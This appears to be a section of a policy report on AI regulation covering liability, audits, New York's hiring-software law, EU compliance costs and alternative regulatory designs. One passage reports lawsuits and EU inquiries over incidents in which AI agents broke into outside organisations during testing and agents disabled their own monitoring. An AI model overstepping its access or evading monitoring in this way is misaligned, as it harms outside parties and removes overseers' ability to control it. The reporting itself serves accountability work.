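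effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through its own records and the buyer's monitoring + exposure through independent audits)

Once the buyer has built its work around the product, switching is expensive. The buyer then has less reason to look for faults, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing.

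| Setting | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0% |

The formula gives zero when audits are strong, even if switching is hard, so the result in the last row is due entirely to the audits. The numbers are invented, and no real audit removes all risk. Still, the model plausibly explains why vendors might produce good documentation for products that keep causing harm.

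An insurer could do some of this independent checking. In the first section's example, a firm with $4 million in assets skipped a $100,000 precaution against $10 million of harm. If the firm had to insure the full $10 million, a fair annual premium, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, would be $200,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it. The firm would save $150,000 a year in premiums, more than the $100,000 cost of the precaution.

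This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took the precaution and roughly how much difference it makes. Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, and some prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Neither the AI Act nor the Colorado, California and New York laws require providers to buy liability insurance, so a firm whose policy excludes AI can go without cover.

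### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* gives legal protection to companies that follow a recognised set of practices. Colorado's 2024 law offered one to a company that discovered and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed a framework such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The state repealed it along with the law's duties. Texas still protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's framework. Texas's intent test gives companies a reason not to measure disparities, and this protection partly offsets that incentive.

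The main argument for safe harbours is certainty. A small company cannot predict how much testing a jury will consider reasonable, but it can follow a published framework. However, companies may do only what the framework requires, because they no longer fear a lawsuit. NIST's framework describes how to govern, map, measure and manage risks, but it sets no thresholds that a system must meet. A lender could follow every step, find that its model wrongly rejects immigrants three times as often as other applicants, and record this as an accepted risk.

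Connecticut offers employers weaker protection than immunity. A state law passed this year will require them to notify people about hiring software from October 2027, but not to audit it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This seems better than immunity, because a good test helps the employer while a token one may not persuade a judge. But employers cannot know in advance how much credit they will get for testing.

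### How duties before release affect lawsuits

A legal duty to test and keep records can make later lawsuits easier to win. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

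The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps part of the idea. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A patient injured by medical software could therefore use a breach of the AI Act as evidence. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. People who lost a loan or a job because of biased software cannot use it, although the withdrawn proposal would have helped them most.

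California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a state can act without a detailed AI statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law protects rights shared by a community.

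The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about its safety. It says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

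The deception claim looks more conventional than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew. For the nuisance claim, the state has to connect a break-in at one company, which exposed five customer datasets, to a danger to the general public. No court has ruled on either claim.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

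The most important remedy may be the court order Bonta is seeking to change OpenAI's practices. If a judge required better isolation before any further hacking tests, OpenAI would have a pre-testing duty that its competitors do not have. The lawsuit may also make companies more secretive. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A company that published nothing would have given the state less to quote, which is a reason to make such reports mandatory for every large developer.

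### Brussels questions two laboratories

The Commission began using its new powers soon after receiving them. In August 2026 it demanded information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

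According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

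Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. One way around the exemption, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a sign that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That reading is debatable, but the Commission can question companies before it settles the matter and can fine any that answer falsely.

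The AI Office still has to judge whether the answers are true. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to verify companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

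### New York's hiring law: 391 employers and 18 audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software for longer than most governments have had any requirements for AI. It began to enforce the law, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, looking for the published audit and the notice that the law requires. They found audits at 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices at 13.

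The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers do not use such software. Others use it but have decided that the law does not apply, for example because they give the score no more weight than an interview. Employers make this judgement themselves and do not have to publish or explain it, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has no such software, is exempt or is breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

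The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. An audit calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. This may be because most tools were fair by this measure, or because employers with low ratios did not publish them. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the software.

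### Two complaints in two years

The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two about hiring software. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

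The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the quality of the company's audit, the independence of its auditor and where it had posted the results. All 32 had published an audit, because the department took their names from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had posted no audit.

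DCWP had told the City Council that it received few complaints and would take an "education-first approach". In its reply to the auditors, it said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But few complaints are weak evidence of compliance. Applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice, so an employer that sends no notice is unlikely to provoke a complaint.

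The fines are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe almost $550,000. If an audit cost $20,000, it would be worth buying if the chance of paying that fine exceeded about 4%. There were two complaints in two years, so an employer could reasonably have estimated a much lower chance. Raising the fine tenfold would help less than finding violators, because a company that expects no inspection can ignore any fine.

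The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The steps it declined addressed the main weakness, so the accepted changes could improve how the department handles complaints without producing many more cases.

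The city's leadership has changed since then. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing city laws in an autumn speech. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department with its own complaint portal.

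It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144 since the audit. It had about 40 lawyers to enforce all its consumer and workplace laws in early 2026, according to Hearing Hearings, a site that summarises council hearings. These lawyers secured $38.9 million from Starbucks over workers' schedules, so the department can win large cases when it has a clear violation and people willing to report it.

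### Federal agencies check themselves

The US government applies duties before use to its own AI through another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as deciding on federal benefits or controlling critical equipment. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to do the following for each high-impact system:

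- test it before use in conditions close to the real ones
- write an impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the agency who did not develop the system
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to limit the damage if it fails
- give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

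An agency must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements. It faces no fine, but for a benefits office that depends on its software, losing it is a stronger threat than most fines.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report waivers to OMB. Small pilot projects are exempt under certain conditions.

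It is unclear how many systems met the requirements by the deadline, how many received waivers and how many the agencies switched off. Those numbers would show whether agencies take the threat of a shutdown seriously, but they would also depend on which systems the agencies classed as high-impact. For example, a benefits agency might use a model to flag suspicious claims and have an official review each flag before stopping a payment. The agency could argue that the official's review, rather than the flag, is the principal basis for the decision. The system would then no longer count as high-impact or need a waiver, much as an employer in New York can avoid the rules there by changing how much weight it gives a score.

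The same memorandum also gives the chief AI officer the conflicting tasks of speeding up the agency's use of AI and deciding whether to waive a safeguard. OMB can question a waiver decision, and Congress or an agency's inspector general can investigate it, but they first need to know that the system exists and what it does.

### Whether fewer people were harmed

These records count documents, complaints and violations, but they do not show whether fewer people unfairly lost a job or a benefit. If an employer in New York tested its software, found a ratio of 0.6 and stopped using it, the law would have protected thousands of applicants, but the employer would have no audit to publish. The low number of published audits could therefore reflect successes as well as violations.

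To measure the law's effect, researchers would need hiring outcomes from before and after it came into force, including from employers that published nothing. They would also need data from similar employers outside the city, because changes in the economy and the software also affect hiring. Employers hold most of these data and have little reason to share them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could provide some of the missing evidence if it obtains selection rates from employers as well as their published audits.

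## What the duties cost and whether they can work

Nobody has measured how much harm these duties prevent, but several organisations have estimated what they cost. Published estimates for one high-risk system under the EU AI Act range from about €10,000 to €400,000, mainly because they count different costs. Most are based on a single study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act.

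### The study behind the figures

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create and estimated the hours each would take, using standard tables from the German statistical office. Including outside services and extra staff, the total came to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost. The most expensive items were accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). Because companies would do some of this work anyway and get faster at it, the team expected the cost to fall by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, by 2025.

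These figures leave out the quality management system, the written procedures a provider needs for design, testing and incidents. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. Those numbers came largely from one expert on medical software at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees.

The European Commission's own impact assessment gave much lower figures. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which restates them, a company that follows standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. These figures leave out the cost of a quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Commission staff considered including it "misleading" because most companies that make AI already had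 such a system. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a start-up that sells hiring software.

The highest figures come from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost for a small or medium-sized business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), by the team behind the original study, disputed both numbers. The €31 billion estimate is unsound because Mueller apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. He also ignored the work that companies do anyway.

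Their answer on the €400,000 is weaker. They suggested that Mueller had added the set-up cost to the annual cost, but they did the same in their own study and got €401,450 as the upper limit for the first year. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor objected more convincingly that the figure is for a firm of 100 people, while Mueller applied it to businesses with up to 50. For a firm of 50, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

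Axel Voss (2022), a German conservative in the European Parliament, argued that the quality system would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profit by 40%. He assumed a profit of €1 million, so the 40% is the same €400,000 cost. That cost applies only to the first year, and in later years the €71,400 cost would reduce profit by about 7%.

Two newer figures are harder to assess. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for systems already under product-safety and quality rules, but it names no source document, so readers cannot check what the range includes. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year, more than €200,000 of it for certification. That figure is too high for most providers of hiring or credit software,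 because they will not need an outside certificate.

### One system or fifty

A company needs only one quality system, so its cost per AI system depends heavily on how many it sells. The 2021 study contains enough detail to calculate how the cost varies. The study's estimate for the quality system includes fees for outside assessors, but most providers can avoid these because the final Act lets them assess themselves.

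A company that starts from nothing would then pay €80,100 to €160,100 for the quality system, €30,000 for information security and €4,800 for training and documents. It would also pay €62,400 a year for someone to run the system. Each product would add €10,000 to €30,000 for documentation and €29,277 for the five requirements. For *n* systems, the first year costs:

€177,300 to €257,300 + *n* × (€39,277 to €59,277)

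| Company | Cost with one system | Cost per system with fifty |
|---|---|---|
| No quality system, assesses itself | €217,000–317,000 | €43,000–64,000 |
| Has a quality system, assesses itself | €79,000–99,000 | €40,000–60,000 |
| No quality system, needs an outside assessor | €294,000–431,000 | €47,000–74,000 |

A newcomer with one product would therefore pay about five times as much per AI system as a company with fifty, and more than the €170,000 it spent developing the product. If the newcomer already has a quality system, its bill falls by about two thirds, so whether to count the quality system matters more than the exact cost of testing or documentation.

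These figures are rough because they use 2021 wages, leave out the cost of lawyers, may count some documentation twice and don't account for work that companies would do anyway. A company with fifty products would probably need more than one person to run its quality system, so its real advantage is somewhat smaller.

For general-purpose models, complying with the duties costs little compared with the budget. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest duties then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules, but its estimate is plausible because tests and reports are inexpensive compared with the computing power for a large model.

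### What the Digital Omnibus was supposed to save

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, its staff estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk rules start later | €68–204 million |
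| The AI Office takes over some national supervision | €3.7 million |
| Mid-sized companies write simpler documents | €2.5 million |
| Providers do not register exempt systems | €0.15 million |

More than half of the total comes from the duty to train staff, which applied to companies regardless of their AI's risk. The European Commission assumed that this duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million from relief for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation. That figure matches the sum of the first and fourth rows, and simpler documentation accounts for about 1% of it.

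The saving from the delay is also uncertain. Based on a survey with 44 responses, Commission staff assumed compliance would cost 34% more without technical standards. Companies avoid that extra cost only if the standards are ready by the new deadline. The proposed registration change would have saved up to 1,485 companies €100 each, but legislators kept the register.

The same document states that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It also acknowledges that the delay postpones the protection of people's rights, but it does not quantify that loss. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers the Commission's changes to data and cybersecurity law.

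### What happened after earlier EU rules

Companies have hardly begun to comply with the high-risk rules, so the best evidence on the rules' economic effects comes from other laws. Of these, economists have most closely studied the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law made about a third of the apps disappear and halved the number of new ones.

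Jia, Jin and Wagman found in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018) that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States in the first months after GDPR took effect.

These results show that a compliance duty can discourage new products, but the size of the effect would probably be different for high-risk AI. The GDPR applied to almost any app that collected personal data, whereas the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Many of the apps that vanished were free and had few users, so their makers had little reason to pay for compliance. A company that sells a loan model to banks has paying customers and can raise its price. But Janssen and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a law that halves their number also prevents some that would have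 become popular.

The investment study covers a short period in which investors did not know how regulators would apply the law. Some of the decline in investment may have come from that uncertainty rather than from the duties. The AI Act also creates such uncertainty. Neither study measured what people gained in privacy.

The EU's medical-device rules of 2017 are a closer comparison because manufacturers must meet them before selling a device, often with an outside assessment. The European Commission found in its *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) that the rules had raised safety standards, but also that assessors became a bottleneck, certification took longer and fewer devices were available. About 90% of the industry's 38,000 manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and their costs were high. To avoid shortages, legislators extended the transition until the end of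 2027 for high-risk devices and 2028 for medium-risk ones.

The Commission was proposing to loosen the rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress their faults. But the repeated delays are documented, and the AI Act has started to face delays too. Providers of hiring and credit software assess their own systems, so they should avoid the worst bottleneck, the shortage of outside assessors. AI in medical devices will often need an assessor from the same small pool.

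### Objections that time and money could meet

In the Commission's 2025 consultations, businesses complained most about missing standards and guidance. Consumer groups, unions and citizens warned against weakening the Act, and some argued that a slower start would discourage companies from investing in compliance. But respondents from all groups, including businesses, asked for targeted changes rather than an overhaul.

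Engineers complain that the requirements are too abstract to apply. In the Commission's survey of companies preparing early for the Act, 75% of those that answered the question named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a problem. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite a review of research on regulation and software in which 255 studies reported a difficulty and 96 of those mentioned abstractness.

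The usual reply is that legislators made the requirements "deliberately abstract" (*Making digital regulation work*, 2025) and left the detail to technical standards. Those standards are late, but software can already do some of the work of turning abstract requirements into specific ones. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested a tool that produced 250 requirements for two systems. Five experts rated a sample of 37, and the majority found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system.

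However, the experts compared the requirements with the text of the Act, and no engineer tried to build anything from them. An engineer may not know how to meet a requirement even if it repeats the law accurately. For example, a developer told to examine old job applications for bias in a hiring tool knows which data to look at, but not how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. The people who write standards could settle that too, if they are willing to choose a number that some companies will fail to meet.

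Regulators' lack of expertise is a more stubborn problem. Guha and co-authors, a group led from Stanford University, examined four common proposals in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They found technical and institutional obstacles to each:

- **Disclosure** is easy to require, but an agency may be unable to verify what a company discloses, and the public may be unable to use it.
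- **Registration** shows an agency what exists, but only if the law can define which systems count, and the systems keep changing.
- **Licensing** requires an agency to know what a safe system looks like, and it can protect established companies from competitors.
- **Auditing** needs agreed methods, access to the system and auditors who do not depend on the companies they check.

They still wanted governments to act. They wanted them to start by getting better at learning about emerging risks, for example by collecting incident reports, and to consider whether an existing law could deal with a given harm.

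Many EU governments told the European Commission that supervising AI takes scarce skills, for which they have to compete with private employers. Pooling experts in the EU's AI Office would reduce the number needed. The Commission estimated that national authorities would need at least 117 specialists to supervise systems built on large general-purpose models, while the AI Office could do the same work with 55. But pooling does not make specialists easier to attract. The Commission assumed that each would cost about €60,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay many times that.

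More staff would also not resolve the conflicts Guha and co-authors describe between goals such as protecting privacy and testing for racial bias. Legislators have to decide which goal comes first, as the EU did with its exception for bias testing.

### Objections that would remain

Many researchers and civil-society groups fear that companies will produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. Burnat and Davidson's model of vendors and buyers supports this fear. They argue that the problem persists because the company under inspection controls much of the evidence. They cite research that found many AI companies had only partly kept their voluntary promises to the White House, and that some of the companies' reports amounted to marketing.

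Documentation sometimes improves the product. The team that assessed its own emotion-recognition software found serious faults only because it had to look for them to complete a questionnaire. The records also help investigators later. Both benefits depend on someone using the documents, and New York has required hiring audits for years but hardly looked at them. Clearer drafting would not change this, but inspections, incident reports from outside the company and penalties based on actual harm could, because a vendor cannot satisfy them by improving its paperwork.

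Critics from industry and civil society agree that empty paperwork is a problem, but industry mostly asks for fewer documents, while civil society asks for more independent checks.

A second lasting problem is that fixed costs favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found signs of this after the GDPR. They studied the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so vendor concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

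The best reply is that governments can lower the fixed cost. Renda and colleagues suggested that small companies share testing facilities and legal advice, and they expected competition to narrow the gap over time. The Commission proposed extending simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. These measures help, but a good test of a loan model costs about the same however many customers the vendor has. Exempting small vendors would remove their disadvantage but also much of the protection, because a company of ten people can sell software that screens a million applicants.

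The third problem is that places with strict rules may lose useful products. COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, predicted in *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry* that assessments of AI devices would take three times as long in the EU as in the United States. Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, was less worried. He said in Clinical Trials Arena's *European AI Act compliance not a cause for panic* (2025) that companies already under the EU's device rules could expect "more of the same". Both statements can be true, because manufacturers already find the existing assessments slow.

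A rule that reduces the number of products may still be working. It has worked if it stops hospitals from buying a program that misses tumours, but patients lose out if a safe program never reaches the EU because its maker cannot afford the assessment. Researchers usually cannot find out how good the missing products were, so they cannot tell these cases apart. Faster assessment would reduce the loss of safe products but not eliminate it.

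### Relying on lawsuits

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would give liability a much larger role. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers of advanced AI pay for certain harms even if they were careful. He also proposes that courts add punitive damages when an accident reveals a risk of far worse harm, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe.

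Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average loss is $1 billion a year, but the company could never pay $1 trillion. If the same practices also carry a 1 in 10 chance each year of a small accident costing $10 million, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for each small accident ($1 billion divided by 0.1). On average, the developer would then pay for the whole risk and would have a reason to reduce it, without an official telling it how.

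The example also shows the difficulties. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is as hard for them as for an agency. The extra damages are 1,000 times the actual harm, but the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Few developers could pay $10 billion, so Weil also wants compulsory insurance, which would require insurers to judge the risk before release. If a disaster came without a smaller accident first, courts would have had no chance to impose the extra damages beforehand.

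His proposal is meant for catastrophes and does little for a rejected job applicant. Liability for ordinary harm still has the limits Shavell described, since the victim has to discover the harm and find a defendant who can pay.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would attach duties to the company instead of the model or its use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest covering companies that spend a large amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. Governments already supervise banks this way, looking at how the whole institution manages risk as well as at each loan.

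Supervising the whole company has a clear advantage for dangers that arise before release. A supervisor could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents during testing, even if no model had crossed a threshold. Rules based on spending also spare small companies and do not go out of date when developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

But that last change could defeat the approach. If a company can build a dangerous model for $50 million, a $1 billion threshold won't cover it. A large developer might also move some of its spending to partners. Most companies that sell hiring or tenant-screening software would fall far below the threshold, so governments would still need other rules for those uses. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine company size with a test based on the model, which limits the burden on small firms but leaves some of these gaps.

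### Sector regulators and supervised trials

Britain's government decided in 2023 to leave most AI regulation to existing authorities, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Many manufacturers of medical devices would prefer the same approach in the EU. A device regulator understands the harm a missed diagnosis can cause, and the manufacturer would have only one set of rules to satisfy.

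The Commission proposed something close to this in December 2025, when it tried to move medical devices out of the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected the idea in their agreement of 7 May 2026 but accepted a similar change for machinery. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* advises manufacturers to build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality systems.

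Relying on sector regulators works best where a strong one exists. No agency approves hiring software before employers use it. A general assistant can give medical, financial and legal advice, and if each regulator handles only its own area, perhaps none will examine the underlying model.

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The AI Act requires member states to provide one for AI. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is not fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable if it injures someone. The company learns how the authority interprets the law, and officials learn how the technology works. Large and small businesses asked the Commission for more of this.

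The best evidence comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2020) found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital afterwards than similar companies that had not. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but the study measured funding and not whether customers were safer.

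Sandboxes reach few companies. The European Commission planned three full-time staff for a sandbox at its AI Office, while expecting the office to supervise at least 230 AI systems. An authority that has spent months helping a company may also find it awkward to punish it later.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, wants private companies to do much of the regulating. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules.

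The private regulators could pay market salaries and would compete to find cheaper and better tests, which would address the shortage of government experts. They would have a wider role than the EU's notified bodies because they would also write the rules. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are closer to this role than the notified bodies are.

AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government check each regulator's results and withdraw the licence of any that missed its target. That might work for systems that read payslips, because an inspector can count their errors. Judging how well a regulator prevents catastrophes would be much harder, because a lax regulator could go years without a catastrophe and look as good as a strict one. Withdrawing a licence would also be hard if only two or three firms had the skills to replace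 the regulator that lost it.

Private regulators would also need the government to set the target, such as an acceptable error rate for a loan model. The AI Act currently leaves that choice to the vendor.
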